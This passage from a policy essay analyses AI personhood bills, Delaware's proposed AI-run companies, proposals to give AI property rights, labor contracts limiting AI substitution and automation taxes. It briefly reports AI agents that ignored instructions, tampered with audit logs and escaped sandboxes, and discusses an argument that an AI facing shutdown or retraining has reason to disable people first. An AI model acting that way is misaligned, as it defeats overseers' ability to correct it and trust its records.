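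Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill to ban AI personhood, told Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that he wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill would make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, even through misuse. Developers could be liable for defects. Victims could also hold a parent company liable if its subsidiary was deliberately given too little money to pay damages, or if layers of companies were used to hide responsibility.

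A company could evade the ban on AI officers by appointing an employee who signs whatever the software proposes. The studies of human review suggest that employees would often do this even if the company did not intend to evade the ban. The bill also leaves unclear whether a contract signed by an AI manager would stand if a court later declared the appointment void, so an innocent supplier might lose a sale.

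HB 469 was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives, and it will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood 94 to 2 in March, but the bill did not become law. Its sponsor told High Plains Public Radio that he may bring back some of his AI proposals (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

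### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's draft bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay set out the plan in Fortune in July 2026. An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, and the company could hold property, take on debts, sue and be sued in its own name. It would need no directors, managers or employees.

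Each AIC would have one member, roughly equivalent to an owner, who could be a person or another company. The member would have to give the AIC adequate capital. In return, the member would have limited liability, meaning they could lose no more than they put in. They would lose this protection if they left the AIC short of capital or used it to commit fraud or willfully break the law.

Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes several other conditions. Before an AIC started work, its owner would have to build limits on its activities into the AI, which would check each planned action against them. The AI would keep a detailed log for officials to review, and the company would tell the people it dealt with that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. The AIC would not be allowed to engage in banking.

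AICs could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months. Most individual tests would be limited to 24 months, and the act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. A committee including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court would decide who could take part, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. The chief justice's seat is awkward because that court could later hear disputes over companies the committee admitted. Spotlight Delaware reports that applicants could also ask for exemptions from other Delaware rules, although Fasken says consumer protection and criminal law would still apply.

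As drafted, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, which makes it harder to pass than an ordinary bill. Legislators return in January 2027.

Delaware has a financial reason to be the first state to offer artificial intelligence companies (AICs). More than 2 million companies have incorporated there, and their fees and taxes reportedly bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. Fasken reports that the Secretary of State has cited potential income from AICs as part of the rationale. In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, said he saw the plan as a way to earn more from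 company registrations "by providing this liability shield".

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, made a similar objection in October. He wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that the proposal could "protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions", and demanded the state's documents by November 9. Meyer dismissed the letter as election-season politics. Burns warned that Congress might take over company law, which would be a larger risk to Delaware.

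Patibanda-Sanchez says in WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* that the purpose is to define "where exactly liability lands" when an AI does something harmful, not to shield anyone. Supporters also argue that AI will do business anyway, perhaps through offshore companies, and that regulators need data on it. Meyer told a call-in show that the state would apply "some loose regulation because we're not really sure where this thing is going".

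The owner of an ordinary LLC also has limited liability, but if its manager defrauds a customer, the customer can sue the manager personally. Prosecutors can also bring charges, and the manager may never work in the industry again. An AIC has no such person to hold responsible unless a court finds that the member was also at fault. The draft tries to address this with presumptions about what the AI knew and intended, but nobody knows how courts would apply them.

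The logs are another weak point. Fasken mentions recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and tampered with audit records. If the AI running the company can alter the log, the log is poor evidence of whether it broke the rules. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the plan, replies that those agents escaped technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), whereas Delaware proposes a legal one. That's true, but a legal sandbox that relies on the AI's own records also depends on technical controls.

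A limited trial could be worthwhile if officials admitted only low-risk businesses and kept the logs themselves. It would reveal less about human influence, since a few dozen small, supervised companies can't show what happens when millions of them compete with companies that employ people. Refusing the trial might not keep AI-run companies out of the market, because Argentina also has plans for them.

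### The case for giving AI rights of its own

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI should be able to own property and make contracts because this would make people safer. They mean AI agents with their own goals, not chatbots that wait for instructions.

Suppose such an agent owns nothing and people can switch it off or retrain it at will. Neither side can rely on the other's promises. People have a reason to shut the agent down before it harms them, and it has a reason to disable them first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

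Contract and property rights are supposed to make peace profitable for an AI agent. If it can sell its work, keep what it earns and sue customers who cheat it, it has something to lose from conflict.

Suppose an agent could steal $100,000, spend it, and afterwards find no one willing to deal with it. If the agent can't own anything, honest work earns it nothing, so it loses no income by stealing. If it can keep $5,000 a month from honest work, the theft is worth 20 months' income, so an agent that expects to work for ten years does better by staying honest.

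Letting AIs own property would also make it possible to punish them. A fine has no effect on an AI without money, but a court could take an AI's savings or cut off its access to computing power. As AI Frontiers points out, this doesn't require the AI to be conscious, since companies respond to fines without having feelings.

The argument assumes that the agent cares about its future income, that others can detect the theft, that courts can enforce a judgment against the agent, and that people have something it wants to buy. The last condition may hold at first, but if AI systems came to do nearly everything better than people and traded mainly with one another, they would lose less income by betraying people. Nobody has shown in practice that owning property makes AI systems more law-abiding.

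Even if the argument is right, it addresses violent conflict between AI and people, not a gradual loss of human influence. Each honest sale would add to the wealth that AI systems control. An AI that obeyed every law could end up owning factories, newspapers and most of the shares in a bank. *How to Count AIs*, the legal paper on corporations for AI agents, relies on voters to limit this wealth, but wealth also affects elections. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would therefore need a limit on how much wealth an AI can accumulate, but a strict limit would weaken the AI's incentive to stay honest.

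Hoel and Aguirre reach the opposite conclusion in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), arguing that companies made up only of machines would lead to human disempowerment. They would require control by a natural person and registration.

Their worry has some support, because a company without staff pays no wages, can work through the night and can reinvest nearly everything it earns. Rivals that employ people may have to copy it or close.

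Their remedy applies to the company instead of the AI, so it would cover an LLC that follows an AI's instructions. But the law would have to define control. If control means only the legal power to dismiss the AI, the member of a Delaware LLC might qualify without ever reading a report. If it means approving important decisions, the rule would preserve more human influence but make the company slower than its rivals. A member can also be another company, so the nearest human owner may be several companies away from the AI.

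### Companies that cost nothing to create

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, asks who pays when an AI entity causes harm. His paper treats personhood mainly as a grant of limited liability, according to the abstract reprinted in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*.

Zucca first argues that capital requirements become ineffective when owners can create AI entities at almost no cost. An owner can divide one business among many companies, each with little money, so that an accident bankrupts only one of them.

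A hypothetical owner has 1,000 AI agents under a law that requires $5,000 of capital per agent. Each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $500,000 accident each year, so the owner can expect about one accident a year. A safety measure costing $100,000 a year would halve that risk and prevent an average of $250,000 of harm a year, so anyone who had to pay for the accidents would buy it.

| How the owner divides the agents | Capital in each company | Victim receives | Owner saves by halving accidents |
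|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 1,000 agents | $5,000,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 a year |
| 100 companies with 10 agents each | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 a year |
| 1,000 companies with one agent each | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 a year |

Total capital is $5 million in every row, so the owner always complies with the law. But only the single company has a reason to spend $100,000 on safety. Dividing the agents into groups of ten already cuts the victim's compensation by nine tenths, which fits Zucca's finding that even entities of a few units keep most of the liability shield.

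A high flat minimum for every company would make splitting expensive, but it would have to be $500,000 to cover this accident, and that would exclude most small businesses. Zucca would instead add up liability across all entities under common control, so that the victim could collect from the owner's other companies. Delaware's committee could also refuse an owner who applied a thousand times. The problem would get worse if the sandbox turned into ordinary law and anyone could register an AIC online.

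Zucca's second point is about insurance. An insurer can cover 1,000 drivers cheaply because they rarely crash on the same day. If 1,000 companies run on the same AI model, one defect can make them all fail at once, so the insurer faces either almost no claims or a thousand. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He argues that developers should bear nearly all the losses that the companies using their models can't pay, and hold enough capital to do so.

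Capital rules for insurers may also fail to reward the prevention of rare disasters. A common standard requires enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of years. A shared failure expected once in 500 years falls outside that standard, so preventing it may not reduce the capital a company must hold. Zucca wants regulators to judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention, as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

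These remedies would make companies run by AI pay for more of the harm they do. They wouldn't preserve human influence directly, since a careful and well-insured AI company could still replace people. But cheap limited liability in effect subsidizes these companies, and removing that subsidy would slow their growth.

### Narrower limits

AI Frontiers proposes denying AI specific powers, such as voting in elections or access to bank accounts and the stock market, instead of banning AI personhood altogether. The voting ban is easy to justify, because a company that could copy an AI voter a million times could decide an election. Barring AI from holding accounts or shares in its own name would keep it from building up independent wealth, and the existing requirement that banks verify their customers' identities would help enforce this.

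Such a ban would do little about influence that passes through human owners. An AI can manage a company's money without having an account in its own name, and it can affect a shareholder vote without owning shares. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm reportedly replaced the outside firms that advised it on voting at American companies with an in-house AI tool. The clients still owned the shares, and JPMorgan still cast the votes. Preventing influence from shifting to AI in this way would take a rule on who decides the vote, such as requiring a fund to have a person decide contested mergers and board elections.

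Agent identification would give each AI agent a credential showing what system it is and who is responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching such identifiers to individual running copies of a system. A supplier could then refuse an order from an agent that nobody was responsible for, and a court could trace 1,000 tiny companies to one owner and add up their debts. An agent could avoid identification by using a person's login, so the rule would work best if banks and payment services had to check for credentials.

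Identifying the owner can be difficult in the United States because the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from a federal requirement to report the people who own or control them. A register of AI agents that led only to a company with unknown owners would be of little use. Identifying owners doesn't prevent delegation to AI, but regulators would need to know the owners to enforce most other limits, and the information could also show how much of the economy AI systems were running.

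Spending caps would require an AI agent to get a person's approval to spend more than a set amount, which limits the damage from a malfunction and leaves larger purchases for people to decide. A company might let its purchasing agent spend $2,000 a day and no more than $20,000 a month. An agent can get around a cap by splitting a purchase into small orders or spreading it over several companies, so the cap has to apply to the owner's total. The cap should also be high enough that requests are rare, because people who approve requests all day tend to let dangerous ones through, as Anthropic's testers did.

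Since January 2026, people sued in California over harm involving an AI system they developed, modified or used can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Under the law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, and defendants can raise other defenses. The law gives companies a reason to supervise their AI agents and costs almost nothing to those whose agents cause no harm. But as AI becomes safer, companies will face fewer lawsuits and have less reason to keep people involved.

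Requiring a natural person to control each company and personally make certain large decisions comes closest to stopping influence from passing to AI through companies that people own. Spending caps could define those decisions, and agent identification could help regulators find companies that ignored the rule. Personhood bans and limits on AI accounts would add little, because the AI in such a company owns nothing. The control requirement would preserve the influence of owners, but not of workers or customers, and it would fail if owners approved whatever the AI proposed. A state acting alone would also struggle to impose it, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run. A Delaware AIC doing business in Ohio could argue that Delaware's rules decide who may manage it.

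## Labor agreements that restrict AI substitution

Workers can gain a say in whether software replaces them through a collective agreement, a contract between an employer and a union. Requiring a human owner to control each company would not give them that say. A union that thinks the employer has broken the agreement can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator, so enforcement doesn't depend on a well-staffed state agency. But the agreement expires, typically after three to six years, and the union then has to win its terms again.

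### Six kinds of clause

| What the clause does | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids replacement | US east coast ports, on fully automated equipment | Automate most of a job and keep a person for the rest |
| Requires notice | Kaiser Permanente, on AI that monitors workers | Install it over the union's objections |
| Requires bargaining before use | Film and television, on AI-generated performers | Refuse to compromise and risk arbitration |
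| Sets a price on substitution | American commercials, on AI-generated performers | Pay |
| Guarantees jobs or retraining | City of Oakland | Leave posts empty when people quit |
| Bars discipline by algorithm | UPS, on GPS data | Find one more piece of evidence |

The International Longshoremen's Association has the strictest of these clauses. Its contract, which covers container ports from Maine to Texas until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment, defined as machinery that works without human interaction. A crane that stacks containers by itself while a remote operator handles the last few feet therefore counts as semi-automated. Employers can introduce such cranes if they agree on staffing with the union, and the contract reportedly ties new ones to extra hiring.

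A duty to bargain is more flexible because the parties can settle each case once they know what the technology does. In Columbus, Ohio, the Transport Workers Union's contract reportedly requires the transit agency to negotiate before it puts driverless vehicles into service.

Severance terms let an employer choose between keeping workers and paying to replace them. Las Vegas hotels agreed in 2023 to pay workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year of service. A housekeeper with ten years of service would get $20,000, less than a year's pay, so the clause softens the loss of her job but does little to prevent it.

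Oakland's 2026 agreement with city workers commits the city to retrain or reassign people instead of laying them off. Promises like this protect current employees but don't stop an employer from shrinking a department as people retire, a gap that also weakens California's layoff notices.

The Teamsters' contract with UPS bars the company from firing a driver based solely on GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. The word "solely" creates the same difficulty as in California's law on automated firing, but UPS drivers have a union to argue the point for them.

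### Hollywood in 2023

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America won a rule that AI output doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or rights. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and must tell writers when material they're given was generated by AI.

The same contract set a minimum number of writers for most television series, rising with the number of episodes. This clause doesn't mention AI, but it may be the writers' best protection against replacement, because a studio that uses AI for half the work still has to hire that many writers.

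The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, mostly won control over digital replicas, which are AI copies of a particular actor's voice or appearance. Producers need the actor's consent for most uses and have to pay. A major limit on this protection is that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, as SAG-AFTRA told its members. For performers created entirely by AI, producers only had to notify the union and bargain with it.

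### The refused "Tilly tax"

In 2025 the Dutch creator of Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, said that a talent agency would soon sign the character, and many actors protested. People in the industry then expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly tax", under which any production that used a synthetic performer would pay a compensation fund what a union actor would have earned for the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that the proposal was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

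Advertisers had already accepted similar terms in the union's 2025 contract for commercials. A producer who uses synthetic performers alongside at least one human principal pays 1.5 session fees, plus the usual minimum payments for airing the advertisement, according to the summary *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*. If a commercial has only synthetic performers, the producer must negotiate rates with the union. SAG-AFTRA's announcement described the terms as removing the economic advantage of synthetic performers. They remove much of it, but producers still save on travel, makeup and studio time.

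### "Significant additional value"

The film and television agreement that SAG-AFTRA members approved in June 2026 sets a test, rather than a fee, for using synthetic performers. Producers declared that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers must notify the union, bargain on a strict schedule, and show that the synthetic performer adds value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If they break these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned.

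Much of the deterrent comes from the possibility of damages higher than the actor's pay. Suppose a role costs a producer $20,000, with $10,000 for the actor and $10,000 for travel, makeup and shooting time, and a synthetic performer would cost $2,000. If damages could never exceed the actor's $10,000, the producer would still save $8,000 per role even if it lost every case. If an arbitrator might award $60,000 and the union had a one in three chance of winning, the expected damages would be $20,000, more than the $18,000 saved.

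The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so it is unclear what an arbitrator would award, or when. If a lower budget counts as value, almost any synthetic performer will qualify. But the phrase refers to value for the motion picture, which suggests something the audience would notice, such as a stunt that no human could survive. An arbitrator could also defer to the producer on artistic matters, as outsiders often do. The first few rulings will probably determine how strictly the clause limits the use of synthetic performers.

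Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the uncertainty itself deters studios, since they take a risk whenever they use a synthetic. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is awkward for a production that has booked its stages and crew. His argument is fair for now, but it is weaker for a large studio that could withstand losing a test case and would welcome a favorable precedent.

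The best-designed part of the clause is the required comparison with replicas. Crabtree-Ireland says synthetics and replicas differ little in what they can do, so as synthetics improve, replicas will too. A synthetic's main remaining advantage will often be that nobody has to consent or be paid, and a producer can hardly present that as value to the film. But the clause guarantees little acting, because a replica "may be considered human performance" for this purpose. A producer could comply with a film in which AI generates many of the performances, provided that real actors agreed and were paid.

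The definition of a synthetic performer leaves another way around the test. It covers only a figure that looks like a natural performer, isn't recognizable as an identifiable one and isn't voiced by a person. An AI-generated body with a hired voice actor would seem to fall outside it, and the producer would have to pay only that one, cheaper performer.

The rest of the AI terms concern replicas. For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. They need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, though they don't have to give the reason unless asked. An actor who supplies a replica made elsewhere must get at least the daily minimum rate.

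SAG-AFTRA's four-year contract with studios and streamers was approved by 91 percent of the members who voted, but only about 19 percent of eligible members took part, according to the Associated Press' *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run for union president, objected that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* (2026). The contract lasts until June 2030, a year longer than usual, which gives studios four years without a renegotiation while the technology improves.

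The Writers Guild's 2026 contract, which members approved in April, also lasts four years but mainly gives the guild more information. According to Mondaq, it provides for regular meetings about how companies use and plan to use AI. Studios must also tell the guild in writing when they license scripts to train a publicly available AI system, and discuss payment. These terms would help writers claim a share of the licensing income, but they give the guild no new way to stop a studio from using a system trained on those scripts. Actors got a similar notice rule in addition to the test for synthetics. The Directors Guild's agreement reinforces directors' authority over AI-generated footage.

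### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider with more than 240,000 employees, negotiated over AI without a crisis like Hollywood's. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes Kaiser's talks with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of the provider's nurses, technicians and other staff. The researchers watched most of the discussions but were not allowed into management's private meetings. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with his own ideas for involving workers, so he was not a fully detached observer.

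The main dispute was over when workers would get involved. Union representatives wanted to take part from the start, when managers decide which problem a system should solve. Managers replied that early decisions involve confidential information, that many departments make them separately, and that Kaiser had to move quickly to stay competitive. They rejected a proposal for union members to join the existing technology committees.

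In August 2025, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions compromised on a task force of five union and five management members that discusses projects affecting more than one region and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers will suggest uses for AI. The agreement, *AI and Technology* (2025), calls for human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate", but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Kaiser must tell the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance.

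Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark but concede that its statement of values sets no clear, enforceable limits. Kaiser can reject the task force's advice. But nurses gain a regular chance to persuade executives, which may matter a good deal because hospital staff often don't use tools they distrust.

Kaiser's older Employment and Income Security Agreement, from the early years of a partnership that began in 1997, probably protects workers more. It shields them from layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology. The agreement helped Kaiser move to electronic medical records. People who know they will keep a job have less reason to resist a new system and more reason to point out its faults.

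A dispute over pay nearly eliminated the AI terms. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for another four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser then ended national bargaining and settled with each local union, attaching the AI terms to every contract. It is unclear how firmly those terms bind Kaiser. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), addressed to three of the unions, moved joint programs, including the frontline teams, into a separate addendum with an initial term ending on December 31, 2026. It doesn't specify whether the AI terms belong in that addendum or in the local contracts. Workers can file grievances under the local contracts, according to OFNHP (2026), a member union.

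### The Ontario arbitration

Hospital workers in Ontario can't legally strike, so an arbitration board writes the contract when talks fail. In August 2026 the Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked, on behalf of 14,000 employees, for advance notice of hospitals' "anticipated" use of AI. Global News reports that the board refused because it found the existing clause on technological change sufficient and the new duty too "onerous". The board reasoned that compliance would be nearly impossible because AI is everywhere in high-tech equipment and suppliers often guard the details as intellectual property.

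The board's objection to the wording was reasonable. A scanner that uses AI to sharpen images probably threatens nobody's job, and a hospital might not know it contains AI. But the union could have asked for notice only of systems that affect staffing, schedules, monitoring or discipline, and a hospital would surely know if it was buying one for those purposes. Kaiser accepted this kind of duty for monitoring. Hospitals could also require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products as a condition of sale.

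Arbitrators in such cases usually try to reproduce the agreement the parties would have reached on their own, so they rarely grant a new kind of right. Arbitration is therefore a poor way to win an industry's first AI clause, although it can spread a clause that other unions have already won.

### German works councils

German employees have these rights by law and don't need to bargain for them. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees in any private workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical equipment capable of monitoring employees' behavior or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021 the employer has also had to inform the council of plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an outside AI expert at the employer's expense.

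German works councils' right to a say in monitoring technology is stronger than American notice clauses because the employer can't go ahead on its own. The right covers a lot of software, since nearly any program that logs who did what can be used to monitor performance. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labor court held that a council had no say when a company let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company couldn't see the data.

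A works council's veto covers monitoring, not the replacement of workers. When a company plans large job cuts, the council can demand negotiations and force the company to compensate affected workers, but it can't stop the cuts. Works councils exist in fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces, mostly large ones, and cover roughly two in five private-sector employees.

### Whom the agreements leave out

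Most American workers have no collective agreement that could restrict AI substitution. Unions represented about 11 percent of wage and salary workers in 2024, and about 7 percent in the private sector. Union membership is also low in France, at about one worker in ten, but agreements cover nearly all employees because the government extends them to employers that didn't sign.

A union's strength depends largely on its ability to strike, and AI weakens strikes. Suppose a strike stops $10 million of sales a day. If software could keep 80 percent of the work going, the company would lose only $2 million a day and could hold out far longer, while the strikers would lose as much pay as before. Kaiser's nurses could strike with some effect because software can't yet do most of their work.

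The 2026 SAG-AFTRA agreement addresses part of this problem. Producers can't use an actor's replica during a strike if they need consent and the actor could refuse to work. The agents' summary includes no such rule for synthetic performers, which could weaken a strike more than replicas if audiences accepted them. The actors' and dockworkers' contracts both expire in 2030, and by then each union may have less leverage to defend its clauses than it had when it won them.

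Labor agreements also don't bind companies that haven't signed them. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for producers that haven't signed its contracts, which puts pressure on anyone who needs professional actors. But a new studio that makes films entirely with synthetic performers doesn't need those actors, owes the union no notice, and can undercut studios that have signed. Union clauses are therefore more secure in industries that are hard to enter, such as ports, than in those where a small team with good software can start a rival business.

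### Proposals for stronger bargaining, and a reply

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to American unions, wants Congress to address the lack of collective bargaining coverage. Its November 2026 brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to act on that knowledge. It backs the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would fine employers that break labor law, ban compulsory anti-union meetings and change who counts as an independent contractor. The institute's earlier paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also calls for bargaining rights for public employees and a clearer right to bargain about AI.

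American employers must bargain over pay and working conditions but can refuse to discuss many business decisions. They generally have to negotiate over the effects of automation, such as severance pay, but often argue that the decision to automate is theirs alone. The proposed right to bargain over that decision would remove this uncertainty and bring unions in earlier, though it wouldn't oblige employers to agree.

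The institute also suggests considering sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, and boards of workers, employers and government representatives. The PRO Act doesn't include sectoral bargaining (Equitable Growth, *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*). Of these proposals, sectoral bargaining would do the most to limit competition from nonunion rivals, since new firms would have to follow the same terms as existing ones.

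Employers answer that bargaining over each system slows them down and exposes confidential plans, as Kaiser's managers argued. Economists have a more general objection, known as the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for expensive equipment, a union can threaten to strike unless workers get part of the return. The company foresees this and invests less. Barry Hirsch reviewed the American research and found that unionized companies tend to invest less in equipment and research than similar nonunion ones. A clause that preserves unneeded jobs also raises prices for customers and may keep out younger workers, who have no vote in the union.

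The objection is serious, but how strong it is depends on the kind of bargaining. A study of German companies by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that giving workers seats on company boards didn't reduce investment and seems to have increased it. Neither finding is about AI, but they suggest that a union that can only demand money after an investment is made may discourage investment more than workers who help plan it. That gives employers a reason to accept the early involvement that Kaiser's managers resisted.

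Sectoral bargaining would still leave out a company with almost no employees, because an agreement about wages, retraining or layoffs would cost it little or nothing. To reach such a company, the agreement would need to charge for using AI in place of workers, as the commercials contract does, and bind companies that never signed it, which only a legislature could require.

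## Taxes on automation and rules that slow it

An automation tax would charge all employers for replacing workers with AI, including those without union contracts. Legislatures could tax the machines and software that replace workers or remove tax advantages that machines already have. They could also control the pace of replacement directly, for instance by requiring a driver in every truck.

### The tax gap between workers and machines

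American tax law can make a machine cheaper than a worker even when the machine costs more before tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of that fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of a machine from taxable profit sooner.

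Suppose a worker costs $80 a day before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $90. With a 25 percent tax on the worker and a 5 percent tax on the machine, the firm pays $100 for the worker and $94.50 for the machine. It buys the machine, although the machine uses $10 more of the economy's resources. The firm would make the same choice for any machine that cost between $80 and about $95 before tax.

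Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Those rates would raise employment by 4 percent and make a separate automation tax unnecessary, because firms would compare workers and machines at prices that reflect their real cost. If Congress kept the existing rates, the best automation tax would be about 10 percent. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 percent. The machine in the example saves 5.5 percent, so the firm would keep the worker. A machine that cost $70 before tax would save 26.5 percent, so the firm would still buy it. The automation tax would raise employment by 1.1 percent and the labor share by 1.9 percentage points.

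Unlike a tax on automation, a tax on all capital also makes it more expensive to replace an old robot with a better one, even though that puts nobody out of work. Short of a full reform, Acemoglu and his co-authors get their best results by raising the automation tax to 12.9 percent and slightly lowering the general tax on capital.

The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that this argument leaves out what displaced workers do next, such as a cashier freed for other work by a self-checkout machine. The example above does assume that the worker's time is worth $80 to another employer. If she moved to a job in which she produced $95 a day, replacing her with a $90 machine would make the economy richer. If she spent a year unemployed, the waste would be much larger than $10 a day. The case for the tax therefore depends on how quickly displaced workers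 find similarly productive work.

The tax advantage for equipment has persisted since 2020. The immediate write-off that Congress introduced in 2017 began to phase out in 2023, but a July 2025 law made it permanent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that if a firm also borrows to buy the equipment and deducts the interest, its effective tax rate can fall below zero. But many firms rent AI instead of buying it. They deduct the rent as an ordinary expense, as they do wages, and pay no payroll tax on it. Stricter depreciation rules would affect these firms only indirectly, through the prices AI companies charge to cover their data centers.

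### How high the tax should be

By default, most economists oppose taxing machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods, because the economy would then produce less than it could. Supporters of an automation tax therefore have to identify something it can do that other taxes can't.

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models a government that sees what people earn but can't tell which workers robots have hurt. In the model, robots replace "routine" workers and raise everyone else's pay. If the government is generous to low earners, a highly paid worker can cut her hours and claim the same support. A robot tax narrows the pay gap, which makes cutting hours less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more.

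Firms in the model buy a robot only if the output it adds covers its cost, including any tax. With a 7 percent tax, a $50,000 robot must add at least $53,500 of output, so the tax stops only purchases that would have been barely profitable. The best rate in the model is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that, when the workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap have retired. Younger people can still choose other occupations, and extra support for routine work would discourage them from learning other skills.

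A government might not let the tax expire. Every later decade will have older routine workers who can no longer retrain, and Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that the government would gain by breaking its promise and taxing robots to help them.

The schedule also assumes that young people know which occupations are safe, which is less plausible now that AI writes software than it was when robots mostly welded car bodies. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that a government should instead begin taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

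*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) calculates the best tax rate on robots without describing how robots replace people. At that rate, the output lost by raising the tax slightly would cancel the benefit of narrower wage gaps, so the calculation mainly requires knowing how much robots change wages at each income level and how much the economy spends on robots. Using American data, the manuscript put the best rate at 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The published version puts it lower, at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*.

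Costinot and Werning find that the best tax on Chinese imports is far smaller than the best tax on robots, although the two have affected American wages about equally. The United States spends much more on these imports than on robots, so taxing them does more damage for the same effect on wages. This may help explain why they also find that the best robot tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

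Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue for slowing automation because displaced workers often can't borrow. Suppose automation costs a worker $100 this year and brings her $108 next year through a better job. If the interest rate is 5 percent, she could borrow $100, repay $105 and come out ahead. If no bank will lend to her, she may fall behind on the rent, and $108 next year won't make up for it. The firm ignores this and automates at the pace that suits someone who can borrow. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain in *The AI Layoff Trap*, this problem would arise even with a single firm. Beraja and Zorzi find that slower automation would help even if the government cared only about efficiency, not redistribution. Because the harm comes from the speed of automation, their argument doesn't support stopping it.

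### Firms that automate too much because their rivals do

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a reason to tax automation that would apply even if the government cared only about profits. When a firm replaces its workers, those workers spend less, and most of the lost sales are at other firms.

Suppose ten equal firms each pay workers $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Automating the task saves a firm S = $70. In the paper's illustration of its model, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay and spend half their income on the industry's products. The industry then loses L = $35 in sales for each automated task, but the firm that automated it loses only a tenth, or $3.50.

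Some tasks are harder to automate than others. If K is the extra cost of fitting AI to the hardest task, and a is the share of tasks that a firm automates, each firm stops when

S − L/10 = K × a,

whereas the firms would earn the most together if they stopped when

S − L = K × a.

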